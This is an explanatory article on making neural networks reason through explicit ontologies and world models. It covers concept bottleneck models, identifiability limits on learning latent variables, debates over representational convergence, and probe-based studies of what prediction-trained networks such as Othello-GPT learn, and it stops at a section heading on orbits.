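# Making neural networks reason through an explicit ontology or world model

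## What does it mean to route a network through an explicit ontology?

Routing a neural network through an explicit ontology means making it describe its input in a stated vocabulary of objects, properties and relations, and then computing the output from that description alone. A driving system of this kind would turn a camera image of a junction into a list of cars, lights and lanes, and a separate step would use the list to determine whether to brake.

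Most neural networks are not routed through an explicit ontology. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error of its output and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Often the target output is already in the recorded data, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video or the moment a human driver pressed the brake. This is training by prediction, and nobody has to explain what the data are about. The numbers in the middle layers are the network's internal representation of its input. Training shapes them only through the final error, so nobody decides in advance what any of them stands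 for.

### Ontology, state and world model

In computer science, an ontology is a stated inventory of the kinds of things, properties and relations that a system uses to describe its domain. Gruber (2008), in *Ontology (Definition)*, describes it as a set of "representational primitives" for modelling a domain, typically classes, attributes and relationships, with definitions that constrain their use. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, but the computing sense concerns only what is "assumed to exist in some relevant domain for some computational purpose", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*. An ontology for the junction might hold the classes car, light and lane, the properties colour, speed and distance, and the relation "is in".

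A state is a full description of one situation in those terms. For a car approaching the junction at 10 metres per second, the state could read:

- light for our lane: red
- stop line: 12 metres ahead
- car A: in our lane, 30 metres ahead, pulling away
- car B: in the crossing lane, 25 metres to the left, approaching

A world model consists of a set of possible states, a rule that assigns each input to a state, and often a further rule for how states change. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, who use the idea to test what trained networks have learned, write the set of states as Φ and the assignment rule as a map φ from inputs to Φ. Data are consistent with the world model when the output depends on the input only through the state:

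y = g(φ(x))

Here x is the camera image, φ(x) is the list, g is a function from lists to commands, and y is the command to brake or not. g can be a line of arithmetic. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. Suppose g outputs the command to brake whenever the light is red and the stop line is within the stopping distance plus a 5-metre margin. The line is 12 metres away, which is less than 15, so the car brakes. With a rule for how states change, the system could also predict where car B will be in one second, and g could use that to brake before a predicted collision.

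Two images that φ maps to the same list must get the same command, however much they differ in rain, shadow or the colour of the buildings. This also means that g can never recover what φ leaves out. If the ontology has no entry for cyclists, no choice of g can make the car brake for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an error of omission and contrasts it with errors of commission, such as an ontology that requires the Earth to be flat.

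Any layered network satisfies the formula, because it can be cut at any layer, with the first part called φ and the rest g. Even a network that goes straight from pixels to brakes therefore has "states", made up of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, and each layer gives a different candidate set. An explicit ontology also requires φ(x) to be expressed in a vocabulary that people or programs can read. Gruber treats an ontology as an interface, and notes that a program may accept statements in its terms while encoding its knowledge internally in some other way. Routing a network through an ontology is stricter, because the network has to compute its output from those terms.

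### Pixels to brakes, with and without a list

The direct route was already in use in 1989, when Dean Pomerleau trained a small network, ALVINN, to predict a vehicle's heading from camera and laser data. *LIDAR-based Driving Path Generation Using Fully Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out that such a system can learn from steering logs and time-stamped images alone, while a system that recognises lanes and vehicles needs people to label them by hand, down to the individual pixels of a lane marking.

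In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) used a short intermediate list of 13 numbers, which a network estimated from each image. These included the car's angle to the road and its distances to lane markings and to the cars ahead. A hand-written controller used the numbers to drive, steering in proportion to the angle minus the ratio of the car's offset from the lane centre to the road's width. In a racing game this system drove without collisions, whereas a network trained to go from image to steering in traffic swerved erratically and often hit the car in front, even on the track that had supplied its training data. The researchers explain that drivers facing nearly the same image may follow, pass on the left or pass on the right, so the steering record gives the network contradictory targets, while the distance to the car ahead has only one correct value.

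The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of using the 13 indicators. The system that used them was trained on 484,815 images with exact labels from the game engine, while the comparison system was trained on a little over 80,000 images labelled only with steering. The game also simulated only multi-lane highway driving, with no junctions.

### Four design choices

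The bottleneck is the layer or interface that all information must pass through to get from input to output. Each named variable in the bottleneck is a concept, such as "light is red". The inference layer, g in the formula, computes the output from the concepts.

People usually supply the vocabulary. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) takes ten clinical variables that radiologists already use to grade knee arthritis, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The choice is harder where no profession has settled the terms, and *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) warns that the right set of road variables may change from one driving scene to another. Designers can also borrow an existing database of concepts, such as Cyc, a large commercial collection of common-sense knowledge, or have another model write the description.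 In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a text caption that a classifier works from. Designers can also leave the vocabulary to training. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes models that split the state into slots, z = (z¹, z², …, zⁿ), one for each object or part of the scene. At the junction, one slot might come to follow car A, but it would have no name until someone inspected it and named it.

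The rules over states may be fixed or learned. The braking rule above is fixed, and a designer can inspect it, or replace it for a country that allows turns on red, without changing φ. Koh and colleagues learned g from data, using a small network for the knee task and a single linear layer for identifying birds. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next state using only fixed rules, with no learnable parameters. One such rule is "if the agent is in cell (1,2), moves right, and cell (1,3) holds no wall, the agent is next in cell (1,3)". This method requires a deterministic, fully visible environment whose rules the designers know completely. The grid games used in the paper meet these conditions, but a real road junction does not.

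A constraint is hard when information can reach the output only through the concepts, and soft when it can bypass them. One soft version adds a training penalty for getting the concepts wrong but doesn't require the output to depend on them. Another adds a residual channel, or side channel, which is a path from input to output that bypasses the concepts. Koh and colleagues explain the drawback of soft constraints. If the network only outputs the concepts alongside the braking command, changing "red" to "green" has no effect on the brakes. With a side channel, the edit may have some effect, but the channel could also be carrying the light's colour, so the edit no longer tests that concept alone. Designers accept this because a side channel can make up for concepts they left out, such as the missing cyclist.

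Softer uses of symbols are common. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) covers systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules or programs. In the papers coded for the survey, the largest share of measured performance gains came from methods in which symbolic knowledge shapes training. Because this is a count of publications, it reflects where people have worked as much as what works best.

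Finally, methods differ in whether training includes the correct value of each concept. Koh and colleagues need these labels for every training image. Andreoni and colleagues give only a few yes-or-no labels for a whole episode, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and rely on the rules to determine the rest. This requires fewer labels but is riskier. Under one of their rules, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. An encoder can satisfy that rule by outputting that there is no agent anywhere, so they had to prevent the training signal from pushing it toward that solution.

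The table places the main families on these choices. The entries describe typical cases, and most families have exceptions.

| Family | Source of vocabulary | Rules over states | Constraint | Concept labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-shaped networks, with laws or symmetries built in | People, from physics | General form fixed, details learned | Hard if in the architecture, soft if a penalty | Often measured quantities |
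| Concept bottlenecks | People, a database or another model | Learned | Hard, or soft with a side channel | Usually yes |
| Language models with named concepts | People or another model | Learned | Often soft | Often from another model |
| Image-to-scene systems with a reasoning program | People | Mostly fixed | Hard | Sometimes; others learn from final answers |
| Concept-grounded world models of Andreoni and colleagues | People | Fixed | Hard | No, only labels for whole episodes |
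| World models written as code | A language model | Written as a program, open to revision | Hard if the planner uses only the program | Usually no |
| Driving systems with a road model | People | Hand-written or learned | Hard in early designs, often soft later | Yes, from simulators or annotators |

### Probes and learned latent states

Researchers can also leave a network as it is and look for concepts inside it afterwards. They train a probe, a small model that reads a quantity such as the colour of the light from the network's internal activity. When Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches on knee x-rays, linear probes on an ordinary network recovered the clinical concepts with an average error of 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On bird photographs, the error rates were about 9% for the probes and 3% for the bottleneck models. This gap is unsurprising, since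 only the bottleneck models had trained on the concepts. The more basic difference is that even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not whether the output depends on it or how to change it without disturbing anything else.

The phrase "world model" is more confusing, because much of the field uses it for systems whose states have no prescribed meaning. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows the state to be an image, a vector of learned numbers, a set of physical quantities or a set of symbols, and reports that in robotics it is mostly video. The word "explicit" is also ambiguous. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls a world model explicit when it has a separate dynamics model that can be run forward, whether or not anyone can read its states. *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*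 (2026) is closer to the sense used here, because its model contains symbolic facts about the environment. It acknowledges that most symbolic approaches depend heavily on handcrafting and do not scale to real-world complexity.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) is a clear case of the learned kind. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed code of the next observation instead of its pixels. One network compresses each image into 192 numbers, and a second predicts the next 192 from the current ones and the action. Another training term spreads the codes out, because otherwise the network could predict perfectly by giving every image the same code. The result looks much like φ plus a rule for how states change, and it contains physical information. In a task where an agent pushes a block, linear probes recovered the block's position with a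 correlation of 0.986 and its angle with 0.902. But the training never assigns any of the 192 numbers to the angle, so a user who knows the true angle has no entry to correct.

An agent clearly doesn't need named states to be competent. The best-known example is Dreamer, a family of agents that practise inside a learned world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reported the first to do so purely from recorded experience. The case for explicit states therefore has to rest on something other than raw performance.

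### Why people want explicit states

Part of the appeal is that people and programs can check the explicit state. If the car ran a red light, an engineer can compare the list from the junction with the image to see whether φ misclassified the red light as green or g had a bad rule. A program can reject impossible states, such as one car in two places.

Correction is the benefit that researchers have measured most directly. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with their true values, the error in the final grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on images from the most often misclassified classes. That second figure overstates the method's benefit, because the added concept came from the correct class, and a user who could pick it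 would already know the answer. The number of corrections also matters. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes synthetic benchmarks for concept bottlenecks, limits how many concepts a user may change in each case.

Explicit states may also carry over to new tasks. Andreoni and colleagues can keep the trained encoder and replace the transition rules or the goal, as long as the list of concepts stays the same. In their tests on two grid games, their method planned more robustly than LeWorldModel in both familiar and altered settings.

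The last hope is that the network will learn from less data. On the knee x-rays, one of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models performed as well as an ordinary network while using about a quarter as many images. On the bird images, the bottleneck models needed little or no less data. Each x-ray also came with ten extra labels from a radiologist, so the method used fewer images but more expert time, which helps only where images are the scarcer of the two.

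## Can prediction alone single out the right ontology?

Labels from radiologists are expensive, so it would help if a network could find the right vocabulary by itself while learning to predict. In general it cannot, because many different descriptions fit the same data exactly, so predictive accuracy cannot distinguish between them. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, since real data have structure that may favour one description, and large networks seem to become more alike as they improve.

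### Size and colour, turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a program draws pictures of a disc. It picks a size z₁ and a colour z₂ (a position on a scale from blue to red), each independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The network receives only the pictures, so size and colour are latent variables, meaning quantities that generate the data but are not observed.

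Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get two other variables:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

A disc with size 1.0 and colour 0.2 has u₁ = 0.57 and u₂ = 0.85. Each new variable is standard normal, since its variance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The two are jointly normal and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent. A second program could therefore sample u₁ and u₂ from the same bell curves, convert them back into a size and a colour, and draw the disc. Both programs produce every picture with the same probability, so even a billion pictures would fit both equally well.

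The rotated description loses no information, so a network can predict anything from u₁ and u₂ that it could predict from size and colour. But raising u₁ by 1 makes the disc 0.71 larger and also moves its colour 0.71 towards blue, so correcting only the size requires changing both u₁ and u₂.

Factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, has the same problem. The review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) explains that infinitely many sets of factor weights have the same likelihood, and that the solution is to add assumptions that no longer hold when the factors are rotated.

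### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem also arises for distributions less symmetric than bell curves. For any two or more independent latent variables z = (z₁, …, z_d) that have a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

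A representation is disentangled when a change in one underlying factor changes only one of its entries. Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the latent variables z. The same representation is completely entangled with respect to f(z), which accounts for the data equally well. The method uses only the data, which are identical under both accounts, so it produces the same representation in either case and must fail to disentangle at least one of the two sets of latent variables.

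The proof reduces every case to a rotation. It stretches each variable separately until it follows a bell curve, rotates the variables together, and then undoes the stretching. Suppose size and colour are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a disc has size 0.9 and colour 0.5. On the bell curve these values correspond to 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.91 and 0.91, and undoing the stretching gives 0.82 and 0.82. The new variables are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each mixes size with colour.

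The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data from independent latent variables, but Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a method could exploit. They conclude that, to succeed, a method needs an inductive bias that makes it settle on particular solutions, and that this bias must suit the data set so that those solutions match the process that generated the data.

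They also tested the usual tool of the time, the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They trained more than 12,000 of these on seven sets of simple images, using six training objectives, six weights on the penalty meant to separate the factors, and 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and penalty weight together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. There was no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. The best settings for one data set and score, when applied to a different data set and score, matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time.

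These networks are old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But we would expect this pattern if several descriptions score almost equally well on the objectives and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

### What breaks the tie

Any remedy has to add something that changes when the variables rotate, and labels are the simplest option. If training has determined the variables up to a rotation, the true sizes and colours of two different discs are enough to solve for that rotation.

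An auxiliary variable is an extra observation that goes with each example, such as where a picture came from. Suppose the variance of size is 4 in pictures from one source, while the variance of colour is still 1. Size and colour remain independent, but the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is now (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A method that requires its variables to be independent within every source would reject the rotated pair.

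Change over time can help in the same way. If a disc's size has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next and its colour 0.5, then u₁ in one frame has a correlation of 0.2 with u₂ in the next. A method that requires each variable to evolve independently can therefore rule out u₁ and u₂. If size and colour change at the same rate, this cross-correlation is zero and the method can't rule them out.

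Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out how far prediction over time gets in exactly that case. LeJEPA is the training recipe behind LeWorldModel. It pulls together the codes of successive observations while keeping the codes as a whole in the shape of a bell curve. In their model world, each latent variable is standard normal and changes by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

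where ρ is the correlation between successive values and η is fresh noise. With ρ = 0.9, a code that is a straight-line function of the latent variables has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. For a purely quadratic code the figure is 0.9² = 0.81, and for a purely cubic one 0.73. Curved codes are harder to predict, so at the optimum only straight-line codes remain. They equal the true latent variables up to a rotation or reflection.

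This guarantee rules out an enormous family of distortions, but it leaves the ambiguity in the disc example unresolved. Klindt and colleagues consider worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, and they prove that within this class the guarantee holds only if the variables are normally distributed. They tested the method on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from normal distributions, a linear fit between the angles and the learned code explained up to 95% of the variance. When the images came from an arm pursuing goals, the fit never explained more than half. Those images broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the distribution.

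The rotation is harmless for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues also prove that a planner finds the same plan in the rotated code as in the true variables if its objective depends only on quantities that a rotation preserves, such as the distance to a goal. The rotation does matter when a task requires moving one object while leaving another alone. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup without disturbing a nearby knife.

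Zheng and colleagues address this with sparsity, in one of the strongest recent results. Each latent variable affects a set of observed quantities, which they call its footprint. If position affects one set of measurements and colour another, rotating the two together produces variables that each affect both sets. The method therefore searches for the rotation of a finished LeJEPA code in which the observations depend on as few variables as possible. They prove that this recovers every latent variable individually, up to order and sign, provided no two footprints are identical and the effects of different variables on an observation do not cancel out. The method needs no labels or image reconstruction.

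How well this works for the disc depends on where the disc can appear in the image. If it always covers the centre, its colour affects the middle pixel but its size does not, so their footprints differ. If it can appear anywhere, size and colour can both affect every pixel, and footprints computed from raw pixels cannot separate them. All tests so far have used simulated or rendered data.

Interventions are the main tool of causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent variables that may influence one another. At a junction, for example, the colour of the light influences the speed of the cars. An intervention changes how one variable behaves and leaves the other mechanisms alone, as when an engineer switches the light by hand. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) summarises the known result that intervening at least once on every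 latent variable is enough to recover them all, up to mixing with their direct causes. The recovered variable for a car's speed might therefore still include some information about the light's colour. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) uses data from varied environments instead of targeted interventions. Under its assumptions, it recovers the full graph of which variable influences which, and each variable up to relabelling and mixing with some of its direct causes.

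These theorems replace the missing labels with assumptions about the world that are hard to check. Klindt and colleagues concede that whether real latent variables are normally distributed is "unknowable from observations alone". *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) argues that most guarantees fail under even mild violations, but identifies partial information that can still be recovered without strong assumptions, such as which latent variables two observations have in common. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) finds that its own results tolerate moderate violations of some assumptions, but expresses doubt that data or theory could ever settle whether a true sparse process lies behind the data. Success is also difficult to measure. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard scores for recovery can systematically produce both false positives and false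 negatives.

Even perfect recovery leaves the variables without names, and some may have their signs reversed.

### Do large networks converge anyway?

The most prominent counterargument comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, the ambiguity might go away as models get larger.

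Huh and colleagues' main measure checks whether two models place the same items close together. For each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, they listed the 10 images that a vision model places closest to it and the 10 captions that a language model places closest to its caption, then computed the share of items that appear on both lists. A score of 1 means identical neighbours, and chance gives about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with vision models, up to 0.16. They also compared 78 vision models on a different set of images and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

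They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best available solution. Deep networks favour simple fits to the data, and larger ones do so more strongly. The researchers also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every image and every text corresponds one-to-one to an underlying event. In that world, a certain kind of learner arrives at the same similarities between events whether it learns from images or text. They acknowledge that the proof does not strictly apply when an image and its caption carry different information, which is nearly always the case.

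Even if the hypothesis were entirely true, convergence would not determine which axes networks use, and an ontology needs those axes. Rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged. For example, the disc with size 1.0 and colour 0.2 is 1.02 units from the average disc, whether one measures in size and colour or in u₁ and u₂. Two networks could therefore have identical neighbours, and a perfect score, while one used size and colour and the other used the mixtures u₁ and u₂.

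Researchers also dispute how much of the convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of images and captions to measure what scores arise by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the neighbour measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. Models increasingly agree on which items belong together across the whole data set, but much less on how far apart those items are.

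Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether models still agree on neighbours in a larger collection, where the nearest items are much closer matches. With 10 neighbours, the score for one image-text pair of models fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. The score held steady when they increased the number of neighbours along with the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because a larger collection makes the 10 nearest neighbours a stricter test. Scale explains part of the drop but cannot explain all of it, because pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same expansion.

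Koepke and colleagues also found that the upward trend levels off for recent language models when reasoning benchmarks measure their ability. In the newest retest, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the captions. They compared 21 language models with a vision model. Using detailed captions written by people, they found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's general knowledge score and its similarity to the vision model, against 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions. They found no significant correlation with mathematics scores. The best image-text pairs reached similarities above 0.3, while models of the same kind reached about 0.5. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) also points to the captions, reporting that the ranking of models changes after correcting for how consistently each one represents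 different captions of the same scene.

Together, the retests support partial convergence between networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text. The two kinds of network represent the same things as similar, at least coarsely, and the match tends to be closer for better language models when the captions are informative.

### Concepts mixed into language models

A more direct argument concerns what next-word prediction does to a language model's internal numbers. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that hidden concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment generate both a text x and the token y that follows it (a token is a word or part of a word). Each concept zᵢ takes one of a fixed set of values. They then derive that the model's internal representation f(x) is approximately

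f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁|x); …; log p(z_ℓ|x)] + b

The brackets contain the logarithms of the probabilities that each concept takes each of its values, given the text. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. For example, after "The dogs were", the probability of "plural" is close to 1, and its logarithm contributes to many of the model's internal numbers, with a different weight for each. If this relation holds, ordinary next-token training has already put human concepts into the network in a simple arrangement.

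The derivation has three conditions. First, the vocabulary must be varied enough that the differences between the model's output vectors for different tokens span its whole internal space, which is easy to accept. Second, the text must almost completely determine the concepts, which is plausible for a long passage but not for a short, ambiguous one. The third, more demanding condition is that any two possible next tokens must imply nearly the same things about the concepts. Liu and colleagues defend this by noting that a single token usually bears on only a few concepts. But "dog" and "dogs" imply opposite things about grammatical number, so that pair alone violates the condition if number is one of the concepts.

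The theorem also assumes that human-interpretable concepts generate the text. It describes how a network would encode such concepts if they were the right latent variables, so it cannot show that they are.

The ambiguity returns in the unknown matrix A because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, many different decompositions give the same representation. To choose one, they assume that only a few concepts are active in any text. They tested the method on five language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, comparing the extracted variables with estimates from pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. The average correlation was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for their best version, against 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for this job. So the method finds something close to the intended concepts, but it relies on the added assumption, and they used labelled pairs to confirm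 the match.

### Shared data and shared biases

Shared training data could explain the agreement between networks without appeal to the structure of reality. Developers train most large models on overlapping collections of internet text and photographs. People wrote those texts and chose what to photograph, at human scale and for human purposes. Koepke and colleagues expect networks trained on such data to agree on broad categories. Huh and colleagues raise a related worry about their own hypothesis, because researchers prefer designs that imitate human reasoning and suit the available hardware. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures in two networks are not enough to establish what either represents.

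A better test would compare networks with very different designs, trained on data from unrelated instruments. There is little evidence of this kind. Huh and colleagues note that robotics, where data are scarcer, had not shown the same convergence as images and text.

A bias shared by networks and people might be enough for someone who wants a readable ontology. If both tend to divide street scenes in the same way, it hardly matters whether that division reflects the structure of the world. But the result then depends on the bias, and the match may not hold in domains where people have supplied less of the data.

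More data and larger models reduce sampling error. With 10,000 times as many pictures, the typical error in an estimated average is 100 times smaller, but size and colour fit exactly as well as u₁ and u₂ at every sample size. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) states that without identifiability, nothing guarantees that a representation matches the truth "even with infinite data and computation". Scale can settle the choice only by strengthening a bias towards one candidate. Huh and colleagues expect it to strengthen the preference for simple fits, but the description that is simplest for a network may not be the one people would write down.

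## What do networks trained only to predict turn out to have learned?

Researchers cannot tell from theory which of many equally good descriptions a network will form, so they have trained networks in small artificial worlds, such as a board game or a simulated solar system, whose true state they know at every step. These networks often encode much of that state and use it to make predictions. But the encoding is usually patchy in ways that ordinary accuracy tests miss, and the networks often fail to build on it when they learn a new task.

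### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), to predict the next move from the moves so far. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, and each move was only a label for a square. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network has 25 million parameters and learns to give every legal move the same probability when the training games consist of random legal moves.

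Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the network's internal activity whether that square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer recovered the board with high accuracy, but linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the internal numbers, did poorly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that memorised games cannot explain the network's success, because it still performed well when Li and colleagues removed large parts of the tree of possible games from its training data.

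The list of moves fully determines the board, so a flexible probe could work out the board from a record of the moves alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this caution about the original result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered it in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained a linear probe to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. It succeeded because the network had encoded the board in these categories, which the first team had not tried. A linear probe for black and white fails because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so its weights would have to change sign with every move.

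*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe's accuracy with a floor, the accuracy that a simple description of the input already gives. For Othello, this description records only who placed each disc and ignores every later change of colour. The linear probe for black and white reaches 0.74, below the floor of 0.80, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks those changes. The probe for "mine" and "yours" reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, so a record of placements cannot explain its score.

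That score shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues altered the internal activity so that the probe read a different board, such as one with a disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) notes that the edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a simple linear edit is enough with the "mine" and "yours" encoding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further support in other networks, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

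### A street map learned from taxi routes

A network can encode its current position and still lack a consistent representation of how positions connect. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes under randomly varied traffic, and a third random walks.

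On the usual tests, nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show why predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a network has learned a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions can also have the same legal next moves and differ only in which moves are legal much later, so a proper test has to compare longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network must have recovered the whole system if its next-step predictions are exactly right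 after every possible sequence, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a network that is right 99.9% of the time.

The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The distinction test takes two different situations and measures what share of the true differences between their continuations the network reproduces. The shortest-routes network scored 0.20 on this test, and the random-walks network scored 1.00.

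The researchers also drew a street map from the routes that the random-walk network generated. It had flyovers above other streets, and streets labelled north-west that ran east. To check whether a few random errors could produce such a map, they inserted errors at the same rate into correct routes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one than the network's.

This can matter when a network has to take a detour. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let it continue. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its journeys legally without detours, but only 69% when they replaced 1% of the turns and 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network still completed 97% when they replaced half of the turns. It coped well despite its impossible map, probably because its training walks had covered a wide variety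 of situations.

Varied training data had the same effect in Othello. A network trained on tournament games failed both the compression and distinction tests and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. A network trained on synthetic games passed both tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The two networks had scored about equally on the ordinary tests.

### The inductive bias probe

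All these tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues instead examined how networks learn new tasks. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data so that people can adapt it to other uses. If it has learned a world model, it should generalise from a few examples by using that model's states, much as a physicist needs few measurements because the laws of motion rule out most explanations. That is, its inductive bias should favour functions of the state.

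For a world with a finite number of states, their test works as follows:

1. Choose the world model to test. In Othello, the map φ turns a list of moves into a board.
2. Invent a task that depends only on the state, by tossing a coin to label each board 0 or 1. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
3. Take a copy of the trained network and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on 100 labelled examples.
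4. Record the copy's answers on other inputs.
5. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, starting from a fresh copy each time.

The answers on unseen boards are neither right nor wrong, since the coin could have landed either way. What matters is which inputs get the same answer. Let m_D(x) be the answer to input x from the copy fine-tuned on data set D. The two measures are:

respecting state = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)]

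distinguishing state = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

The first is high if two lists of moves that reach the same board get the same answer. The second is high if lists that reach different boards do not consistently get the same answer. Both are necessary, because a network that answers 0 to everything would score perfectly on the first without distinguishing any boards. Even a perfect learner's answers for two different boards would match half the time by chance, so it would get only 0.5 on the second formula. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

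The Othello test used 210 openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders, because otherwise a network could have scored well just by registering which squares the players had used, without working out the colours of the discs.

Quantities such as speed or force need a more general version of the test. It measures how close a network's answers to two inputs are across many invented tasks, and compares this with how close the answers of an oracle are. The oracle is a simple learner that receives the true state directly. If the network generalises from the state, it should give similar answers to two inputs whenever the oracle does.

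### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

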